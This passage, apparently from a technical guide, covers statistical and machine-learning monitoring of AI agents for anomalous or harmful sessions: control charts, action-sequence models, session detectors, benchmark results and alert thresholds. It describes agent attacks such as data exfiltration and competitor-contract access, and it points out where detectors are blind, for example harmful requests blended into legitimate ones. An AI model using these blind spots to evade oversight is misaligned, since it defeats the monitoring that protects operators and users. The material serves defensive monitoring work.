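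After restarting a repaired agent, the company can make the CUSUM more sensitive by starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. If a one-sigma shift is already present at the restart, this cuts the average detection time from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

### Comparing the charts

These average run lengths come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, with the shifts converted into calls per hour for the 200-call agent. The EWMA uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, and the two-sided CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

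| True average | Shift | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 210 | 0.5σ | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 220 | 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 240 | 2σ | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 260 | 3σ | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM and EWMA detect a rise of 20 calls an hour about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and they also give fewer false alarms. The software maker JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* gives matching figures for the Shewhart chart and CUSUM, and shows that the Shewhart chart becomes faster at about 2.5 standard deviations. Its advantage for large shifts is less than one reading in the table. But the table covers only changes that last. If the agent makes 280 calls in one hour and then returns to normal, the Shewhart chart raises an alarm, while the CUSUM rises by only 3.5 and then usually falls back towards zero.

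The CUSUM and EWMA perform almost identically here, so the more convenient one is a reasonable choice. Bourazas reports a proof that no chart with the same false-alarm rate is faster on average than the CUSUM at detecting a shift of exactly 2k. But nobody knows the size of an attack or fault in advance, and the EWMA is slightly faster for shifts of two standard deviations.

Both the textbook chapter and Bourazas note that people often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together. Running both produces more false alarms than running one, and with the settings in the table there could be a false alarm as often as every 206 readings. Moving the Shewhart limits out to 3.5 standard deviations restores the interval to about 380 readings, and the chart would still flag the hour with 280 calls.

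All these charts track the average. An agent that alternates between stalling and rushing can keep its average at 200 while its standard deviation grows from 20 to 30. To detect this, the textbook chapter recommends a separate CUSUM of

v = (√|z| − 0.822)/0.349

which rises when readings move further from the average in either direction. With k = 0.25 and h = 6, it detects that 50% increase in about 19 readings, whereas a Shewhart chart of v with the same false-alarm rate takes about 103. Since v also responds to changes in the average, reviewers need to look at both CUSUMs to tell which has changed.

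### When the stated false-alarm rates are wrong

The run lengths in the table are accurate only if μ and σ are known exactly and the readings are independent and normally distributed. Agent data can violate all of these conditions, usually in ways that cause more false alarms.

Even with well-behaved data, the company has only estimates of μ and σ. If a σ estimated from 20 readings is 16% too low, a typical error, the "three-sigma" limits are actually at 2.52 standard deviations, and the Shewhart chart gives a false alarm every 85 readings instead of every 370. The textbook chapter describes a correction that widens the limits to allow for this uncertainty. In its example with 100 baseline readings, L for the EWMA rises from 2.938 to 3.384. This keeps the interval between false alarms at 465 readings or more in about 90% of cases and slows detection only slightly.

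**Autocorrelation** means that readings close together in time resemble one another. A long job or a backlog that spans several hours will cause it. This leads to more false alarms because a busy hour makes the next hour busier too, and a CUSUM adds up both as if they were separate evidence. Bourazas gives the example of a one-sided CUSUM designed for a false alarm every 200 readings. When half of each reading's departure from the average carries over to the next, false alarms come every 38 readings. When busy hours tend to follow quiet ones instead, the interval grows to 743 readings, and real changes become harder to detect.

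The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors. Suppose that half of the 200-call agent's departure from its average in one hour carries over to the next. After an hour with 240 calls, the prediction is 220, so a reading of 226 is 6 calls above the prediction instead of 26 above the average. But the predictions also adapt to a real change. If the agent's average rises by 20 calls and stays there, the average error drops to 10 after the first hour. With the usual k and h, the CUSUM would take nearly 30 hours to detect the rise instead of about 10.

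**Heavy tails** mean that extreme readings are more common than a bell curve predicts. Alkahtani (2013), in *Robustness of DEWMA versus EWMA Control Charts to Non-Normal Processes*, simulated EWMA charts designed to give a false alarm every 370 readings. The table shows the results for a symmetrical heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) and the lopsided exponential distribution. The Shewhart figures come from the formula 1/p.

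| Chart | Bell curve | Heavy tails | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA, λ = 0.1 | 370 | 269 | 271 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2 | 370 | 188 | 163 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.5 | 369 | 102 | 77 |
| Shewhart | 370 | 76 | 55 |

A small λ helps because the average of many readings is closer to a bell curve than the readings themselves. Borror, Montgomery and Runger had earlier shown that a suitably designed EWMA stays close to its stated false-alarm rate with both skewed and heavy-tailed data. Human and colleagues tested more distributions and found that charts with λ of 0.1 or 0.2 were not robust. With λ = 0.05, the EWMA still averaged about 370 readings between false alarms for most distributions, but only 281 when one reading in twenty came from a distribution five times as wide. An agent that sometimes gets stuck retrying produces a similar pattern of occasional extreme readings, so an EWMA of its raw call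 counts will probably give more false alarms than the standard tables suggest.

For the CUSUM, Chatterjee and Qiu (2009), in *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits*, found that the real interval between false alarms could be much shorter or much longer than the stated one, depending on the shape of the data. Their solution uses the bootstrap, a method that creates artificial samples from the data already collected. In its simplest form, it works like this:

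1. Draw readings at random from the clean baseline, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Feed them to the CUSUM until it raises an alarm, and note how many readings that took.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the results.
4. Adjust h until the average matches the desired interval.

Chatterjee and Qiu's full method first smooths the baseline distribution, then sets the threshold by how long ago the sum was last zero. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) recommends the same kind of calibration for the EWMA's L when the distribution is uncertain.

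Drawing single hours destroys autocorrelation, so the company should draw blocks of consecutive hours or apply the method to prediction errors. The bootstrap also can't make up for a baseline that is too short. If the four-week sample contains no quarter-end, the simulated runs won't contain one either.

### Applications to language models

Researchers have started to apply these charts to language models and agents. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) puts Shewhart limits on a statistic that summarises the behaviour of a group of agents, and *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) uses a one-sided CUSUM to detect changes in networks of agents. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that monitoring deployed models is a natural use for such methods. She warns that successive interactions depend on one another, because users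 adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into the model. Her article contains no experiments.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test design that a company could copy. It runs CUSUM, EWMA and three other detectors on metrics from each turn of a conversation, usually averaged over the last 20 turns. Successive averages share 19 of their 20 turns, so they are almost perfectly correlated even when the turns themselves are independent, and textbook run lengths would be badly wrong. The paper instead estimates false-alarm rates from randomly reordered data and from conversations in which nothing changes. It counts an alarm before the change as false and an alarm within 33 turns after the change as a detection.

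Conversations differ from the hourly activity of agents that use tools. The run lengths given earlier come from calculations and simulations, and are good evidence of how the methods compare under known conditions. To measure the actual false alarm rate on its own agents, the company should run the chosen chart on several weeks of normal data kept out of the baseline. If it also repeats a significance test after every reading, it needs a test that stays valid under continuous checking.

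### Matching the method to the change

| Change | Example | Suitable method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden spike | One hour with 280 calls | Shewhart chart or z-score; robust z-score if the baseline may contain bad data | Heavy tails cause false alarms |
| Small lasting shift | Average rises from 200 to 220 | CUSUM with k = 0.5, or EWMA with λ = 0.2 | Autocorrelation causes false alarms |
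| Slow trend | Average rises by two calls a week | CUSUM with a small k, or EWMA with a small λ, on daily totals | A baseline that updates itself can absorb the trend |
| Rare events | Access denials, normally one every ten hours | Poisson limit over a longer window, or Poisson CUSUM; negative binomial limit if the events cluster | Only certain false-alarm rates are possible |

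## Detecting unusual action sequences and unusual sessions

A chart of calls per hour tracks one metric and ignores the order of the calls. An agent can steal data by searching the customer database, compressing the results and uploading them, all without exceeding any limit. To catch this, a company needs a model of which actions normally follow which, or a detector that combines several metrics from a session.

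### Predicting the next action

The simplest sequence model is a table showing how often each action follows each other action (a first-order Markov chain). Suppose the accounts agent that handled invoice 4471 has only three tools. Counting the actions in its past sessions gives these invented probabilities, and each row adds up to 1:

| Previous action | Database query | File read | Email | End of session |
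|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Database query | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| File read | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Email | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The anomaly score comes from the surprise of each action, measured in bits:

surprise = −log₂(probability)

An action with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits. The next table shows scores for the invoice session and for an odd session in which the agent twice reads a file and emails somebody, without querying the database.

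| Step | Invoice session | Surprise (bits) | Odd session | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query | 0.15 | File read | 3.47 |
| 2 | File read | 1.32 | Email | 2.00 |
| 3 | Query | 0.74 | File read | 6.64 |
| 4 | Query | 1.74 | Email | 2.00 |
| 5 | Email | 2.00 | End | 0.15 |
| 6 | End | 0.15 | | |
| Average | | 1.02 | | 2.85 |

Average surprise is better than total surprise for comparing sessions, because the total grows with length. Twenty routine repeat queries add about 35 bits, which would make any long session look strange. But an average can hide one odd step. If a 50-step session contains a single 6.64-bit step and the others average 1 bit, its average is only 1.11 bits. The highest surprise in each session is therefore worth recording as well.

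Another method raises an alert when an action is not among the k most likely. With k = 3, the invoice session passes, and the odd session triggers an alert at its second file read. With k = 2, the invoice session also triggers an alert, because an email is only the third most likely action after a query, even though it happens 25% of the time. This method is easy to explain, but it ignores the size of the probabilities. With k = 3, a session that starts with an email passes, although starting with an email is as rare as reading a file after an email.

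Pairs that never occurred in the baseline have a probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise. The usual fix is to add 1 to every count. If no query followed any of the 1,000 emails in the baseline, the estimated probability becomes 1/1,004, a surprise of about 10 bits.

A table that uses only the previous action can also miss the theft from the customer database. If the agent often compresses query results for storage and often uploads compressed reports, each pair of actions is ordinary and only the combination of all three is unusual. Longer histories solve this but need far more data. For an agent with 30 tools, the table has 900 entries with one previous action, 27,000 with two and 810,000 with three. Neural networks can estimate the probabilities without storing every combination. DeepLog, a 2017 detector for computer system logs, uses a neural network to predict the next log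 entry and flags any entry that is not among the most likely predictions.

None of this helps detect the attack on invoice 4471 if the model's only input is tool names. Opening the competitor's contract is still a file read, so the score stays at 1.02. The company could split "file read" into two actions, one for the contract of the supplier named in the task and one for any other contract. Someone would have to think of this distinction in advance, but the attack would then stand out.

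### Learning the rules of a workflow

*TraceAegis* describes a way to learn such distinctions from past traces. Its detector works like this:

1. It sorts the tools into levels according to the order in which they appear in normal traces. Tools that can appear in either order share a level.
2. It splits each trace into short paths through the levels.
3. A language model turns each path into a rule with conditions, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
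4. When a new trace arrives, the detector checks whether its paths have appeared before. If they have, a language model checks whether the conditions match.

Learning the rules requires only normal traces. The test used two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. Each had 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces followed an unseen path, and half followed a familiar path with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

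The table compares the detector with the same language models judging traces without the learned rules. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate (also called recall) as 2 × precision × true-positive rate/(precision + true-positive rate). The false-positive rates are calculated from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy figures.

| Agent | Language model | F1 without rules | F1 with rules | False-positive rate with rules |
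|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 7.7% |
| Hospital | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 3.3% |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.648 | 0.936 | 6.0% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.842 | 0.932 | 7.0% |

The rules help. In the purchasing test, the detector found all 150 traces with unseen paths, and with either of these models it found 130 of the 150 traces with wrong content. But at these false-positive rates, the company with 100,000 sessions a day would get about 3,300 to 7,700 false alerts a day.

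The detector also ran on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. It caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that the company's testers had planted. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this exercise, so it is hard to know how useful the detector would be there.

All three agents follow largely fixed workflows. An assistant whose users can ask for almost anything would produce many new but harmless paths. The matching is also lenient, since a set of conditions passes if one item is similar, and extra items don't matter. An attacker might avoid detection by adding a harmful request to a legitimate one. Because the detector never discards a learned relationship, a bad trace in the baseline could also stay acceptable indefinitely.

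### Training a language model on damaged traces

*TrajAD* trains a language model on examples of agents making errors. Few datasets contain such examples, so the researchers made their own from successful runs of 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming and web browsing. In each run they introduced an error at one step, such as a wrong argument or a pointless loop, and had a language model write the rest of the run. They knew which step they had changed, so they didn't have to label the errors by hand. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% of them and with the labelled location in 94.5%.

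The final dataset pairs 31,742 damaged runs with their originals. Training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on this dataset raised its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and damaged runs) from 70.4% to 81.8%. The share of runs in which the model identified the faulty step rose from 5.5% to 53.8%. Identifying the step helps a reviewer, who could start reading there.

To test whether the skill carries over, the researchers trained a version without any tasks from simulated physical environments and tested it on those tasks. It scored 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% for a model trained on all the tasks. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because the model could not have memorised the tasks it was tested on. However, its success at locating errors fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

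The main results are less certain. The paper reserves 10% of the runs for testing but does not report whether each damaged run is kept in the same split as its original. In a random split, about nine in ten damaged test runs would have their original in the training data, and the model might benefit from having seen it. The model may also have partly learned to recognise the writing style of the language model that completed the damaged runs, a cue that is absent from real mistakes.

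### Comparing whole sessions

Other detectors ignore order and describe each session with a list of numbers, called a feature vector. For the invoice session, the list could contain the seven metrics from the first section, including 5 calls and 184 KB read. The detector looks for lists that differ from the rest.

**Isolation Forest** does this by cutting the data at random:

1. Draw a random sample of sessions, usually 256.
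2. Pick a feature at random, then a random cutting point between its lowest and highest values, and split the sample there.
3. Keep splitting each part until every session is alone or the tree reaches a set depth.
4. Repeat with hundreds of samples and average the number of cuts needed to isolate each session.

Unusual sessions need fewer cuts. If 255 sessions read between 100 and 300 KB and one reads 5,000 KB, a random cut on that feature has a 96% chance of isolating the large one immediately. The anomaly score is

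score = 2^(−average cuts/c)

where c is the average number of cuts expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 sessions. A session that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs only 4 scores 0.76. The method needs no labels, but irrelevant features weaken it because it wastes cuts on them.

An **autoencoder** is a neural network trained to compress the list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the original list from them. It is trained on normal sessions, so it restores those well. All features are first put on the same scale, and the anomaly score is the average squared difference between their original and restored values. An autoencoder can also learn how features relate to each other. If sessions with more calls normally read more data, it may be inaccurate when restoring a session that makes few calls but reads a lot of data, even if neither number is unusual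 alone. Simpler distance measures can use such correlations too.

### A test with 18 features

Uddin and Hajira (2026), in *AegisUI*, compared both methods with a classifier. Their data were descriptions of screens that an agent generates, with buttons, forms and links to data. They created 3,000 harmless descriptions and made 1,000 malicious ones by altering harmless ones. In one type of attack, a button labelled "View invoice" deletes the user's account. The 18 features included the number of components, how deeply they were nested, and a count of sensitive words such as "password".

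The autoencoder compressed the 18 features into 8 numbers. Uddin and Hajira trained it on 2,400 harmless descriptions and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors on those same descriptions, so 5% of them exceeded it. Of 600 new harmless descriptions, 39 (6.5%) exceeded it. Autoencoders usually reconstruct their training data a little better than new data, so a threshold set this way tends to give more false alarms than planned, but the difference here is small enough to be chance.

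The table gives the results for 200 malicious and 600 harmless descriptions. A random forest is a classifier that combines many decision trees and, unlike Isolation Forest, learns from labelled examples.

| Detector | Training data | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | Unlabelled mixture | 43.5% | 4.7% | 75.7% | 0.822 |
| Autoencoder | Harmless only | 73.5% | 6.5% | 79.0% | 0.863 |
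| Random forest | Labelled mixture | 74.0% | 0.5% | 98.0% | 0.952 |

The autoencoder caught almost as many attacks as the random forest, but with 13 times as many false alarms. Uddin and Hajira recommend it for new systems because it needs no examples of attacks. This is slightly overstated, because they used such examples when designing it. They chose to compress each description to 8 numbers partly because a version with 16 also restored malicious descriptions well.

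### Why harmful sessions can lie inside the normal range

A detector that sees only feature vectors must give two sessions with the same vector the same score. The attack on invoice 4471 leaves all seven of the session's features almost unchanged. Isolation Forest therefore needs as many cuts to isolate this session as an ordinary one, and the autoencoder reconstructs it just as well. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the attack would also flag a large share of normal sessions.

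The screens in *AegisUI* show the same problem. Isolation Forest missed 113 of the 200 attacks because, according to Uddin and Hajira, it mainly catches extreme values. The random forest missed 52, mostly manipulated buttons and some data leaks, which change one or two components of an otherwise normal screen. One feature measured mismatches between a button's label and its hidden action, but the researchers divided the number of mismatches by the number of components, so one bad button on a screen with 20 components scored only 0.05. The raw count or the worst single mismatch would probably have worked better.

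More training on the same features doesn't solve this, because they don't contain the necessary information. The company could add a feature that counts files belonging to a supplier not named in the task. The attack on the invoice would then score 1, while nearly every normal session would score 0. But features like this are close to fixed rules and have the same weakness against new attacks.

### How much labels help

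*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, with 25 detectors. Groups of agents solved puzzles modelled on escape rooms, where each small task has a known answer, so a program could label every action as correct or failed. The test data contained 17,180 actions by agents running on five language models, and 19.7% of the actions failed. These anomalies are all mistakes, such as wrong calculations, rather than attacks.

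The researchers tested the detectors with four levels of supervision: no labels, normal examples only, labels for 5% of the failures, and labels for everything. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of correct actions not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Labels used in training | AUROC | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
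| Random guessing | None | 0.494 | 0.176 | 0.498 |
| Isolation Forest | None | 0.543 | 0.281 | 0.562 |
| Gemma4-E4B (language model) | None | 0.596 | 0.332 | 0.593 |
| Autoencoder | Normal only | 0.511 | 0.296 | 0.571 |
| One-class SVM (draws a boundary around normal data) | Normal only | 0.600 | 0.293 | 0.570 |
| DOMINANT (autoencoder for networks) | Normal only | 0.702 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| Gemma4-31B (language model) | Six examples in the prompt | 0.628 | 0.348 | 0.600 |
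| DeepSAD (neural network) | 5% of failures | 0.803 | 0.490 | 0.690 |
| Random forest | All | 0.863 | 0.594 | 0.754 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | All | 0.878 | 0.587 | 0.749 |

The detectors trained without labels were barely better than guessing. Isolation Forest and the autoencoder did much worse here than in *AegisUI*, where their AUROCs were 0.822 and 0.863. This is probably because a mistake in reasoning hardly affects the features that Ma and colleagues used, which were response times, token counts and a numerical summary of the text. In *AegisUI*, adding extra fields to a form directly changes the number of components.

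Labelling just 5% of the failures made a big difference. If the 5% refers to failures in the training data, that is about 135 examples. The company with ten harmful sessions a day would need two weeks to collect that many, even if it recognised every one. Zavrak found a similar pattern with real attacks on one benchmark, where AUROC rose from 0.584 with 1% of the training labels to 0.800 with 10% and 0.944 with all of them. Training first on harmless sessions alone did not reduce the number of labels needed.

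The F1 scores in this table are higher than they would be in practice, because Ma and colleagues set each cutoff using the true number of failures in the test data, which nobody knows when monitoring live agents. Even with that advantage, about 41% of the actions that XGBoost flagged were real failures, and it missed about 41% of the failures.

Detectors designed for groups of agents did not always perform well. BlindGuard, which trains only on normal data, had an AUROC of 0.415, so it tended to rank failed actions as more normal than correct ones. Another such detector, G-Safeguard, reached 0.834 with full labels.

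When one mistake led to more, the detectors caught on average 29% of the first mistakes in the chain and 47% of those in the middle. Their average AUROC was just 0.51 for mistakes in choosing which puzzle to solve next, which requires planning several steps ahead. One language-model detector's AUROC varied by nearly 0.38 depending on which language model the agent ran on, while detectors trained with labels varied less.

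The gap between detectors trained with and without labels may be exaggerated. The researchers split the data at random by action, so actions from one run can fall in both the training and test sets. These actions have overlapping features, because each action's text summary covers everything written from the start of the run to that action. The agents also attempted the same 200 rooms with each of the five language models. A detector trained with labels can use these overlaps by learning which runs or rooms went badly, while one trained without labels can gain much less from them.

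### How test design changes the result

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the training data. Zavrak measured one form of it by testing classifiers on new tasks. As described earlier, the classifier that saw only the outline of each session did much worse on these tasks. Classifiers that could read the arguments and results lost less, but their AUROC still fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

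Changing the benchmark had a larger effect than changing the classifier. XGBoost's AUROC fell from the 0.975 mentioned earlier to 0.758 on ATBench, which has shorter sessions, subtler attacks and over 2,000 different tools. XGBoost scored 0.986 on a mixture of datasets, but one of them contained only harmless sessions from a different kind of agent, so the classifier could score well partly by recognising which dataset a session came from. The 0.758 is probably a better guide to performance on varied tasks.

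A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. On the main benchmark, XGBoost and a random forest had AUROCs within 0.001 of each other, but at the default cutoff XGBoost flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions and the random forest flagged 19.1%.

### The detector with a 66.7% false-positive rate

Zavrak also reports that an earlier detector had a false-positive rate of 66.7% on benign data. That figure comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) and is based on only 15 benign traces. The detector labelled ten of them malicious and the other five suspicious. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

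The detector labelled only nine of the 15 malicious traces malicious, a slightly lower rate than for harmless traces. If "suspicious" also counts as an alert, both rates are 100%. Either way, its verdicts in this test did not help distinguish attacks from normal work.

Zavrak's comparison table lists the detector as XGBoost or a random forest, but it was a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The 66.7% therefore does not measure how well those classifiers or statistical anomaly detection perform.

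Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The dataset's breakdown suggests a somewhat lower share, since nearly a quarter of the examples came from general collections about helpfulness and factual accuracy. But the dataset contained few harmless agent traces, so the model apparently learned to treat any series of steps as a threat. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model described this as data theft. Telling the model in the prompt that most workflows are harmless didn't change the overall results. It answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, so knowing about attacks didn't enable it to recognise them in traces.

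### What artificial traces leave out

Artificial traces are useful because researchers know exactly what is wrong with each one and can make thousands without exposing customer data. Most of the tests in this section use artificial traces or staged tasks.

Attacks made from templates can share accidental features, such as a phrase or a typical length, and a detector can learn these instead of the attack, which usually makes the true-positive rate look too high. Artificial harmless traces tend to lack the retries, outages and strange requests that real agents encounter, which makes the false-positive rate look too low. Uddin and Hajira acknowledge that real systems are more varied than their data and that they didn't test attackers who deliberately evade the 18 features. Del Rosario's detector is an exception, since a lack of harmless examples made its results worse.

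The company can avoid most of these problems by testing on its own traces:

- Put whole tasks, and all the runs of each task, in either the training set or the test set.
- Keep any altered trace in the same set as its original.
- Use harmless traces from a later period than the training data.
- Stage attacks on working agents, using the same language models for the attacked and harmless sessions.
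- Report the true-positive rate separately for each type of attack.

The number of harmless test sessions limits how low a false-positive rate the company can claim. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. After 600 sessions without a false alarm, the rate could still be 0.5%, which would mean 500 false alarms a day at 100,000 sessions a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, or roughly seven hours of the company's normal activity.

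## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector gives each session a score, and the company has to decide how high the score must be before somebody reviews it. A good detector makes this choice easier, but the right threshold depends more on how rare harmful sessions are and how many alerts people have time to read.

### Why most alerts are false

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how precision depends on the base rate. Write TPR for the true-positive rate, FPR for the false-positive rate and π for the base rate. Harmful sessions that raise an alert make up TPR × π of all sessions, and harmless ones that raise an alert make up FPR × (1 − π). Precision is the harmful part divided by the total:

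precision = TPR × π/(TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Suppose the company's detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The company's 10 harmful sessions a day would produce 8 true alerts, and its 99,990 harmless sessions would produce about 1,000 false ones. The precision is 8/1,008, or 0.8%, so reviewers would dismiss about 125 false alerts for every real one.

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

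odds that an alert is real = odds before the alert × TPR/FPR

Here TPR/FPR is 80, so an alert raises the odds of harm from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 125. For half the alerts to be real, the ratio would have to be about 10,000. The company could reach that by cutting the false-positive rate to 0.008% while still catching 80% of harmful sessions. Catching every harmful session would help much less, raising the ratio only to 100.

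Axelsson (1999) brought this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small office network that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. For two thirds of alarms to be real, a detector that catches all of these records can raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it catches 70% of them at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

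Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be. He expected a security officer who gets mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm, even if there are few enough to investigate. He described the necessary false-alarm rate as perhaps unattainable. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of his paper, softens this to "perhaps in some cases".

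He acknowledged that his numbers were assumptions, but his argument depends only on the base rate being low. The company has ten harmful sessions in 100,000, five times the rate in his example. By his two-thirds standard, it could still allow only about five false alerts a day.

Published tests of agent monitors often use much higher base rates. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that break their instructions, a language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. About 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, a base rate the paper calls realistic, so the judge's precision was 60%. At the company's base rate, the same judge would produce about 5,600 false alerts a day and have a precision of 0.17%.

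Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, make this conversion for their own detector, which looks for silent failures, where an agent leaves a task unfinished without reporting an error. In one set of 165 test runs, 87% had failed, and the detector's precision was 97.8%. Flagging runs at random would have given a precision of 87%. They calculate that, with the same true-positive rate of 63% and false-positive rate of 10%, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

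### Working backwards from the number of reviews

A company usually knows how many alerts its staff can review before it knows much about the detector. Suppose they can review 50 a day. If 8 of those alerts are real, 42 can be false, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.04% across 99,990 harmless sessions. If only 3 are real, 47 can be false, and the limit is still about 0.05%. The company can therefore set a target for false positives without knowing the true-positive rate precisely.

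If ten sessions a day are harmful, 50 daily alerts can have a precision of at most 20%. Reviewers will spend most of their time on harmless sessions even if the detector catches every harmful one. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend setting the threshold based on how many alerts an operations team can handle.

If alerts arrive independently and average 50 a day, nearly half of all days will have more than 50. Lowering the average to 38 reduces that share to about one day in 40. Alerts with a shared cause, such as a broken database, will still produce some much busier days.

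A target of 0.04% is far stricter than some research on agents requires. *AgentForesight* (2026), a paper on predicting failures in groups of agents, accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 20% on safe runs for deployment. The paper's own auditor, a trained language model, had a rate of 2.37%, compared with 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 86% for GPT-4.1. With 100,000 sessions a day, even a rate of 2.37% would produce about 2,370 false alarms a day, 47 times what the company can review.

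### Reading both rates from the same curve

The figure of 8 true alerts among 50 assumes that the company can cut false positives from 1% to 0.04% and still catch 80% of harmful sessions. With a stricter threshold, the same detector would miss some of those sessions.

Suppose the scores of harmless sessions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful sessions follow the same curve shifted up by 3.17 points. At a threshold of 2.33, the detector catches 80% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones, the same rates used so far. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises.

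| Threshold | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 80% | 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.8% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 53% | 100 | 5.3 | 5% |
| 3.35 | 0.04% | 43% | 40 | 4.3 | 10% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 29% | 10 | 2.9 | 23% |

At the threshold that fits the review team's capacity, the company catches 4.3 harmful sessions a day rather than 8. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the true-positive and false-positive rates always have to come from the same threshold. If a vendor quotes them from different thresholds, they don't show how the detector would perform at any one setting.

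The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, from one so high that nothing raises an alert to one so low that everything does. The area under the curve is the AUROC. The detector in the table misses more than half of the harmful sessions at the lowest threshold practical for the company, despite its high AUROC of 0.987.

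AUROC hides this because it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. The company can use only the part of the curve below about 0.04%, which is 1/2,500 of its width. The most useful number for this choice is the true-positive rate at the highest false-positive rate the company can tolerate.

A monitor's AUROC can fall while its results at a chosen false-positive limit improve. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives an example from tests of monitors that read a language model's internal activity. On one dataset, tuning a monitor for false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But with thresholds set to keep false positives under 10%, its true-positive rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and its actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The researchers had already seen the test results when they tried this, and a version tuned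 for a 5% limit did worse, with its true-positive rate falling from 71.9% to 57.4%. The example therefore doesn't establish a reliable way to train monitors.

Overall accuracy, the share of sessions sorted correctly, is even less helpful. The detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate is 99.0% accurate, while a program that never raises an alert is 99.99% accurate.

### What precision-recall curves add

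A precision-recall curve plots precision against the true-positive rate (recall) at every threshold. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the example of a classifier that sorts 20 cases with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%. If ten of the cases are positive, its precision is 60%. If only five are positive, its precision falls to 33%. The drop appears on the precision-recall curve, but accuracy stays at 60% and the classifier's point on the ROC curve doesn't move.

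With a known base rate, the precision-recall curve and the ROC curve contain the same information, because each point on one corresponds to a point on the other. The precision-recall curve makes the reviewers' workload easier to see, but its baseline depends on the base rate. Flagging sessions at random gives a precision equal to the base rate, which is 0.01% for the company and 87% in the test by Naagarajan and Streif. The company should therefore redraw a benchmark's precision-recall curve by taking the benchmark's true-positive and false-positive rates and recalculating precision with its own base rate.

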